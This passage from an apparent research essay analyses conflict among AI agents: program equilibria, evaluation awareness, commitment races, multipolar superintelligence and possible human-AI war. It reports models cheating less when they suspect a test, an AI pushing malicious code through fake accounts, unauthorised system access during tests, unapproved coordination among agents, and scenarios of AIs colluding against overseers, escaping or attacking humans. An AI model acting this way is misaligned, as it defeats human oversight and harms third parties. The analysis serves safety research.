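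The table shows what a player receives from three possible programs. The "matching program" is the one that Tennenholtz proposes:

| Own program | Rival submits the matching program | Rival submits "always defect" |
|---|---|---|
| Matching program | 3 | 1 |
| "Always cooperate" | 0 | 0 |
| "Always defect" | 1 | 1 |

If the rival submits the matching program, the best reply is to submit it too. Any other program differs from the rival's text, so the rival defects and the player earns at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so mutual cooperation is stable even though the players will never meet again and no authority punishes cheating. Mutual defection is also stable, because no program earns more than 1 against one that always defects, so the ability to read programs makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

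This seems to solve both of Fearon's main problems. Another agent can read the program's text to learn what it will do, and the program can't later do something different. In the security game, an actor could safely show restraint only if it put the chance of the other's restraint above two-thirds. An agent that could read the other's decision in advance would not have to estimate that chance.

The solution requires readable code, and each side needs proof that the code it reads is the code that will run. Both are hard to get under anarchy. In Tennenholtz's setting, a shared computer runs both programs, so nobody can show one program and use another. Two hostile agents would first have to find a computer that both trusted, and whoever controlled that computer would have some of the power of an authority above them. A chip that certifies which program it is running could replace the shared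 computer, but both agents would have to trust the chip's maker. The proof would also have to cover everything an agent controls, because an agent could run a peaceful program on the inspected machine and prepare an attack from another one.

Exact matching is also fragile. If one programmer types an extra space, the two texts no longer match and both programs defect, even though the space changes nothing else about how they behave. Two companies that wrote their agents separately would almost never produce the same text. Even two agents from one company would stop matching if only one of them was updated.

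A program could instead simulate its rival to see what it would do. But if the rival also simulates, each program has to simulate the other simulating it, and so on endlessly. In 2019, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this. It occasionally cooperates without running a simulation, perhaps 5% of the time. Otherwise it simulates its rival playing against it and copies the rival's choice. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without simulating further, after about 20 runs on average, and every run above it copies that choice. A rival that always defects gets the payoff of 5 only one time in twenty, for an average of 1.2, so it does worse than a cooperator.

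Extra spaces in a rival's code don't affect Oesterheld's program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* extends his approach to a much wider range of agreements, but proves that programs of this kind can't reach all the agreements in Tennenholtz's theory unless they share a source of random numbers. The programs also still need access to the rival's real code.

### Copies of the same model

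Copies of one AI model come closest to meeting Tennenholtz's condition. An agent can check that another agent's weights are identical to its own without understanding them. Two copies might cooperate even without reading each other's weights, because each can expect the other to reason as it does. If both are certain to make the same choice, each gets 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, so cooperation looks better.

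Some decision theorists reject this reasoning. They say that one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, so each copy still gains by defecting, whatever the other does. Others reply that a copy that reasons this way can expect its twin to do the same, and will end up with a payoff of 1. Whether copies cooperate may therefore depend on which kind of reasoning they learned in training.

Even copies that accept the argument for cooperation must be fairly similar for cooperating to be the better choice. Let q be the chance that the other copy makes the same choice. The expected payoff is 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q, from defecting. Cooperating is therefore better only if q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

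Two copies of a model may fall short of this because identical weights don't guarantee identical behaviour. One copy may be working for a buyer and the other for a seller, and their instructions and memories affect what they do. Payne's war games between copies of the same model ranged from a long standoff to a quick defeat, so sharing weights isn't enough to prevent a fight, at least when the copies have orders to lead rival countries. People also disagree about what counts as one agent, so peace between copies might not be peace between separate agents.

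### Models that suspect a test

Agents built on different models would have to predict each other, which is much harder than comparing files. A neural network consists of an enormous number of weights, with no readable line of code for cooperating with its equals, and researchers can't reliably work out from the weights how the model will behave in a new situation. An owner may also refuse to show the weights, since a rival with a complete copy would have the model itself. States face a similar difficulty when they can prove their strength only by revealing secrets that an enemy could use.

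An agent could instead test the other model by giving it a chance to cheat and watching what it does. This works only if the model behaves the same way when it thinks nobody is testing it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it, and in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the technical report on this work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

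A model can notice that it is being tested, as this one was, and carry on as usual, so the 96% figure doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own audit comes a little closer to measuring the effect. Investigators looked at the model's internal states, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test had shaped what the model did. The judge connected this awareness to a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

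A small experiment suggests that an agent can behave very differently when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment that tempted it to cheat, but in only 7% when an added line explained that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single environment, and the researcher calls the work very tentative. But an agent that judged Fable 5.2 by an obvious test of this kind would have underestimated its cheating by a factor of almost five.

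Passing a test is weaker evidence that an agent is peaceful if hostile agents can recognise tests. Suppose half of all agents are hostile. Peaceful agents always pass a test, and hostile ones pass only if they recognise it as a test. If hostile agents recognise half of all tests, an agent that passes has a two-thirds chance of being peaceful. If they recognise nine in ten, the chance is only about 53%, barely above the 50% before the test. Passing ten independent tests would raise it to about 74%, but not if hostile agents behaved well until they had clear proof that the situation was real.

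Asking a model about its intentions may not help much either. In July 2026, during AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the tests. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). The attempt did no real harm.

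Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then tested the model in simulated versions of the incident. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. A rival agent that had relied on the model's answers would have been badly misled, even if the model had no plan to deceive anyone.

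Still, AI agents are in some ways easier to study than governments. Anthropic's researchers can test their own models in large numbers of simulated situations and look inside them for signs that awareness of being watched affects a decision. Nobody can do either with a foreign leader. But a rival agent normally lacks this access, so at present private information is probably a smaller problem between an agent and its developer than between two agents with different owners.

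### Promises that an owner can overrule

Even an agent with completely readable intentions might be unable to keep a promise, because someone else could change them. The AI safety researcher known as davidad, who wrote *AI Neorealism* (2022), therefore worries that corrigible AIs may be unable to make binding commitments to each other. He thinks that if new technology also favoured attackers, militaries using such AIs might do best to strike first, at high risk, and to answer each attack with a larger one until the conflict threatened human survival.

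For example, the AIs of two armies might agree not to attack each other's satellites. Each AI may fully intend to keep the agreement and may even be able to prove that intention. But either army's general can order an attack the next morning, and a corrigible AI will obey, so its promise is only as reliable as the general's. Because both AIs know this, they face the same problem as two states that can't commit to keeping an agreement.

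How serious this is depends on what kind of correction the AI accepts. If the general could switch the AI off but couldn't order it to attack, the AI could still credibly promise not to attack, because being switched off wouldn't make it break that promise. It couldn't credibly promise to defend an ally, since the general could switch it off just when the ally needed help. A promise of peace could therefore survive the form of corrigibility that safety researchers discuss most, which is accepting shutdown. But few armies would want a weapon that refused their orders, so davidad's worry seems well founded in the military case he describes.

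An escaped agent would avoid this problem because it has no owner to overrule it. But it might be able to rewrite its own code, and then its promise would last only until it wanted to do so. To make a binding promise, it would have to give up that ability in a way that others could check.

### Racing to make commitments

Agents that could bind themselves would face a different danger, that of unequal agreements. Tennenholtz proved that when programs can read each other, many agreements can be stable, including unequal ones. His general result is that any outcome the players can produce is stable as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could hold it down to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, one program might always cooperate while the other cooperates only half the time. The first player then gets 1.5 on average and the second gets 4, but the first still does better than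 the 1 it would get if both defected. So agents that can keep any bargain still have to settle which one to make, and the agent that commits first may get the better terms.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) explains why this could go wrong. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other driver now has to swerve or crash. Each driver therefore wants to throw theirs away first, and if they do it at the same moment, both crash.

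Kokotajlo expects the same of agents that care only about the consequences of their choices. Such an agent gives in to credible threats because resisting would make things worse, and it makes threats whenever it expects others to give in. It would benefit from thinking longer before it commits, but another agent may commit first, so it has reason to commit before it understands the situation well.

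This could lead to war even between agents that want only to be treated fairly. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide early on to punish bullies severely, but that use different mathematical definitions of a fair deal. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, as bullying. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for.

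Suppose that agent A can have 6 points while B has 12, and that each further point for A takes 2 from B. The Nash solution gives A 6 and B 12, since 6 × 12 is the largest product available. Either agent could get at most 12, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them 8. If A insists on 8 and B insists on 12, each sees the other as greedy and has already promised to fight greed. They fight because both keep promises they made too early, even though neither misjudged the other's strength.

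*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives a simpler case, in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If verifying what the other has done takes time, both may lock in their demands before they find out. An AI could promise to drop its demand if the other had made the same one. But the other might then insist on 60%, knowing it would get its way, so each has some reason to make its demand unconditional.

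The Center's researchers hope to make such conflicts less destructive without settling who is right. The agents would keep their original demands, but would agree in advance on a less harmful way to fight if those demands proved incompatible. In one example, two agents that fail to agree both try to take over, which is bad but better than one of them setting off a doomsday device, as would have happened without the agreement. The researchers think advanced AIs will probably use such agreements anyway, but worry that an early commitment could rule them out.

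It is hard to say how likely commitment races are. People rarely fight to the death over a threat, partly because they care about their reputations and partly because they can't bind themselves so firmly. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could make an unbreakable commitment by altering its code, and might care less about its reputation. Agents might avoid these races by learning to ignore commitments that others make in order to exploit them. In a game of chicken, a driver gains nothing by throwing away the steering wheel if the other driver is known never to swerve for people who do that. But an agent has to adopt this policy before it meets the threat and convince others that it has, which is itself a kind of early commitment. Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is big, and nobody has yet seen a commitment race between AIs outside thought experiments.

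### Harm and rationality

Whether agents can read each other's intentions and keep promises matters only if they can hurt each other. The most likely way is a cyberattack, which could delete an agent's files, steal the accounts it uses to pay for computing power or shut down the machines it runs on. Current models have some of the necessary skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

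The victims in these cases were organisations, and an agent with backups in many places would be harder to hurt. But among agents without such backups, the means of attack could make a security dilemma worse. An agent that looks for flaws in its own software to repair them also learns how to attack others that use the same software. A victim may also be unable to tell who attacked it, which weakens the threat of retaliation.

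Mearsheimer assumes that actors are rational, which requires them to think strategically about how to survive. Today's models can do this in games that require it, but they don't do it consistently, as Mythos 5's invalid reasoning shows. How far ahead an agent plans depends on its training and its task. A state expects to exist for centuries, and even a company under pressure from investors usually plans some years ahead, but an agent booking a trip may have only an afternoon.

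Agents with short time horizons are less likely to arm, but their promises are also harder to trust. States and companies often keep their word because they expect to need each other again, while an agent that will soon stop running has no reputation of its own to protect. In Chupilkin's games, every match with a known final round ended in war. An agent with a goal that takes years would have more reason to keep its promises, but also more reason to prepare for an attack.

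## What a measure against one competition does to the other

A measure that calms a race between companies may do nothing for agents that fear one another, and a tool that helps agents trust one another may endanger the people they work for. To predict such effects, we have to count developers and independent AI actors separately. An independent AI actor is an AI, or a group of AIs acting together, whose goals and decisions are separate from those of other AIs. The two numbers can differ in either direction:

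| | One independent AI actor | Many independent AI actors |
|---|---|---|
| **One developer** | A company's agents share a goal and act together | A company runs agents for customers who want opposite things, such as buyers and sellers |
| **Many developers** | The American and Chinese AIs in *AI 2027* make a deal and build a successor that serves them both | Rival companies' agents pursue different goals and make no lasting deal |

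The number of running agents is also a poor guide. METR and Redwood Research found that in the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI ran separately worked together in ways the company had not approved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not know what the agents were doing. Jang's *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance* reports that over a million agents registered within days on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If most of them ran on a few companies' models, they may have been much less independent than the number suggests.

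### Whether several superintelligences are safer than one

In *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper from 2023, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that people would probably be safer with several superintelligences than with one. They call a future under one superintelligence unipolar and a future that several of them shape multipolar. (Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, makes much the same distinction.)

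Suppose each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that it shares humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. People could also gain influence by joining coalitions of AIs, as small states do through alliances. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a long war between AIs could kill people as bystanders, but tentatively judge the multipolar future to be safer.

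This argument works best if each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. If each of ten independent AIs has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But developers use similar training methods, so the same mistake could misalign all ten. If the AIs always turned out alike, the chance would still be 10%.

The argument also assumes that the friendly AIs could protect people from the others. If a single hostile AI could do irreversible harm, for instance by releasing an engineered virus, each additional AI would add to the danger. Even if each of ten AIs independently had a 90% chance of being aligned, the chance that all ten were aligned would be about 35%.

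Most of the paper asks which future is more likely. In the simplest model, the first AI attacks the second as soon as it can, while the second prepares a defence. The result depends on three lengths of time:

- Lag time (LT) is how long after the first AI the second one begins to develop.
- Attack time (AT) is how long the first AI needs to plan and carry out its attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long the second AI needs to protect itself.

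Both AIs also need time to become capable of attack or defence, but this time is the same for both in the model, so it cancels out. The attack succeeds, and the future is unipolar, if attack time is less than lag time plus defence time (AT < LT + DT). In one example, attack time is 100, defence time is 50 and lag time is 51, so the attack comes just before the defence is ready at 101. If both AIs had fewer resources, so that attack and defence each took 50% longer while the lag stayed at 51, the attack would come at 150 and the defence would be ready at 126, so both AIs would survive.

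Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let the AIs decide whether to attack. An AI that values victory at 10, peace at 6 and a failed attack at 2 will attack if it thinks its chance of success is above one-half. If retaliation lowers the value of a failed attack to −2, the chance has to be above two-thirds. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, because a stronger rival might strike while the AI is still preparing its own attack. Having more rivals also favours defence, since an attacker has to defeat all of them to win.

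Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making failed attacks worse for the attacker, limiting the resources AIs can use, repairing software flaws early and keeping AIs unsure of who is ahead. They then turn from AI actors to developers and consider increasing the number of projects that build advanced AI, which would shorten the lag between them. They acknowledge that more projects would make it harder for humanity to decide never to build power-seeking AI, and harder to detect and disable any that someone did build. They conclude that increasing the number may not make people safer overall.

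Their argument supports having several developers only if the developers' AIs become separate actors instead of joining forces, and arrive close enough together for the later ones to survive. The harm from the extra racing must also be smaller than the benefit of the extra AIs. Suppose one careful developer has a 50% chance of building an aligned AI, while five hurried ones have a 10% chance each. Even if a single aligned AI were enough to protect everyone, the five would produce at least one only 41% of the time, so the careful developer would be the safer choice.

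### War between humans and AI

Conflict between humans and AI is different from both the race among developers and anarchy among AI agents. It is easy to confuse with anarchy among agents, because an AI that "seeks power to be safe" might want safety from people or from other AIs. Totschnig (2023) argues in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* that writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that an AI might see people as a threat to its existence and try to eliminate them.

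In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026), Goldstein applies Fearon's theory of war to this conflict. He considers AIs that have goals at odds with people's, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humans. Much weaker AIs would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain.

One challenge to Goldstein's argument is that AIs have no government, so they might be unable to coordinate well enough to fight a war. Goldstein answers that they could form one in stages, beginning with strikes by AI workers and ending with their own police and taxes. They could also fight without a government, as guerrillas do in civil wars. An effective AI government would by definition end anarchy among the agents it ruled, but it would also make them far more dangerous to people.

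Goldstein gives three main reasons why humans and AIs might fail to make a deal that both would prefer to war, or to limit a war once it began:

- **Information failures.** The two sides may disagree about who would win. Nobody has ever fought such a war, and an AI's score on a test doesn't translate into a chance of victory. Some people may also assume that AIs will always be obedient, and so feel certain of winning.
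- **Power shifts.** AIs are becoming more capable, so people can't rely on them to keep a bargain that they made when they were weaker. People might therefore want to fight early, and the AIs might strike first because they expect this. Some bargains would themselves shift power. An AI that accepted an off switch, for instance, would be less able to resist later demands.
- **Missing focal points.** Enemies sometimes limit a war by stopping at an obvious line, such as a coast or the use of poison gas, without having to discuss it. AIs may have no civilians or cities that humans could agree to spare in return for the safety of their own. Their data centres may even be inside human cities.

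Goldstein describes the choice between limited and total war as a Stag Hunt. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side shows restraint, it gets 0 and its enemy gets 0.3. Let q be the chance that the enemy shows restraint. The expected value of restraint is 0.4q and that of total war is 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q), so restraint is better only if q is above one-half. Without an obvious line that each side expects the other to respect, both may doubt that q is that high.

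The main objection is that people might not be able to negotiate with an AI. A reader of the introduction to *Will AI and humanity go to war?* that Goldstein posted online compared dangerous AI to a hurricane or an asteroid, and thought that how ants might negotiate with humans was a small part of the ants' problem. Goldstein partly avoids this objection by considering only AIs of roughly human power. But the rapid improvement that makes the power shifts in his theory so dangerous would also shorten the period in which AIs are strong enough to fight but weak enough to bargain. His theory is therefore most useful if AI progress is slow or people deliberately slow it.

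Some of his remedies would affect other conflicts. He suggests giving each AI a strong national identity as part of a human state, so that AIs don't unite against people. This could make a war between humans and AIs less likely, but an AI that identified with its country might also adopt the country's enemies as its own.

### A treaty between states to slow down

A treaty to slow AI development acts on the race between states. In Roussel and colleagues' model, both states can find it rational to pause. The slowdown gives developers time to make their AIs safer, so fewer agents should escape or develop goals that nobody intended.

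A treaty could therefore reduce anarchy among AI agents indirectly, by leaving fewer agents that no owner controls. Limits on computing power could also slow attacks by AIs, as in the lag model. A cap on new capabilities would slow the power shifts that Goldstein fears.

A treaty that covered only the training of new models would leave companies free to run millions of copies of the old ones. Any copies that had already escaped would be as unprotected as before. A pause could also let weaker developers catch up, so that more AIs would be about equally strong. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein might welcome this because one AI would then find it harder to defeat the rest. But each AI would also have more rivals capable of hurting it.

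The way states enforce the treaty matters too. If they relied on sabotage, an AI that wanted to survive would have a reason to copy itself out of any data centre that might be attacked. If they asked their AIs to monitor the treaty, as Rendall and colleagues suggest AI could do for arms control, they would need to be sure that the AIs were not making a deal of their own, as the AIs do in *AI 2027*. Human inspectors and simple instruments would be slower but would not give the AIs this opportunity.

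### Tools that let agents verify one another

Verification tools can reduce the effects of anarchy among AI agents, because agents that can check one another's code and make binding promises have less reason to arm.

The Polarity Problem seems to recommend the opposite. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein want AIs to know less about one another's capabilities, so that none can be confident of winning. They assume in their models that AIs can't avoid a conflict by bargaining, whereas in Fearon's theory secrets can prevent a bargain. The two recommendations are compatible if a tool reveals what an agent intends but not where it is vulnerable. But complete access to its code could reveal both.

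Better verification might also help states, since two armies' AIs could prove that neither was preparing an attack. Its effect on the race between companies is less clear. Businesses would probably give more work to agents that could deal safely with strangers' agents, and the extra revenue could give developers more reason to race.

The greatest danger is that agents able to trust one another could combine against their principals. A bank might use one company's AI to trade and another company's AI to check the trades. If the trader offers the checker computing time in return for hiding its losses, the checker may refuse because it can't be sure the trader will keep its word. A binding promise would remove that doubt. Goldstein borrows an example from the strategist Thomas Schelling, in which one man with six bullets can hold off a mob of twenty if its members can't coordinate. A tool that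 let AIs trust one another would make it easier for them to coordinate against their principals.

Goldstein suggests building AIs with very different architectures so that they find it harder to work together. But this could make it harder for them to settle their disputes peacefully. A verification system that shows every promise to both agents' owners might work better. The bank would then learn of the bribe before the checker could accept it. Such a system wouldn't control escaped agents, but they would have to find another way to trust each other.

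### Spreading AI among many developers

In *Two AI futures to choose from*, Naam argues for a world in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI and no single system dominates. Spreading AI among many developers is one way to pursue this, and its first effect is to add competitors to the race among companies and governments. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous.

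The opposite measure would be to merge developers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds that a merger would probably reduce racing between Western companies, but that China might respond by speeding up. Competition can also improve safety by giving companies reason to examine each other's systems and to look more responsible than their rivals. Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power. For example, a single project could more easily build AI that was secretly loyal to a small group, because fewer outside experts could expose it.

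This is a strong argument for having several developers, but it is about power among people. It would still apply if every AI were perfectly obedient, so it doesn't show that rival AIs would keep one another in check.

Spreading AI could worsen anarchy among AI agents. More agents would deal with unfamiliar agents, with no common authority over their owners, and it would be more likely that some careless developer let an agent escape. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) favours designing AI for a world of many actors, but accepts that decentralisation alone guarantees nothing and recommends institutions such as reputation systems. These are harder to apply to AIs than to people, because AIs often deal with each other anonymously and an owner can retrain an AI or hide who is responsible for it.

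Wide access to AI doesn't necessarily produce many independent AI actors. If a billion people used models from three companies, those models might share weaknesses that an attacker could exploit everywhere at once. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that AIs with different weaknesses are harder for one attacker to defeat, but that a method for aligning one kind of AI may not work on another. If the goal is for AIs to balance one another, differences in how developers build them therefore matter more than the number of developers, and each new design will probably need its own safety work.
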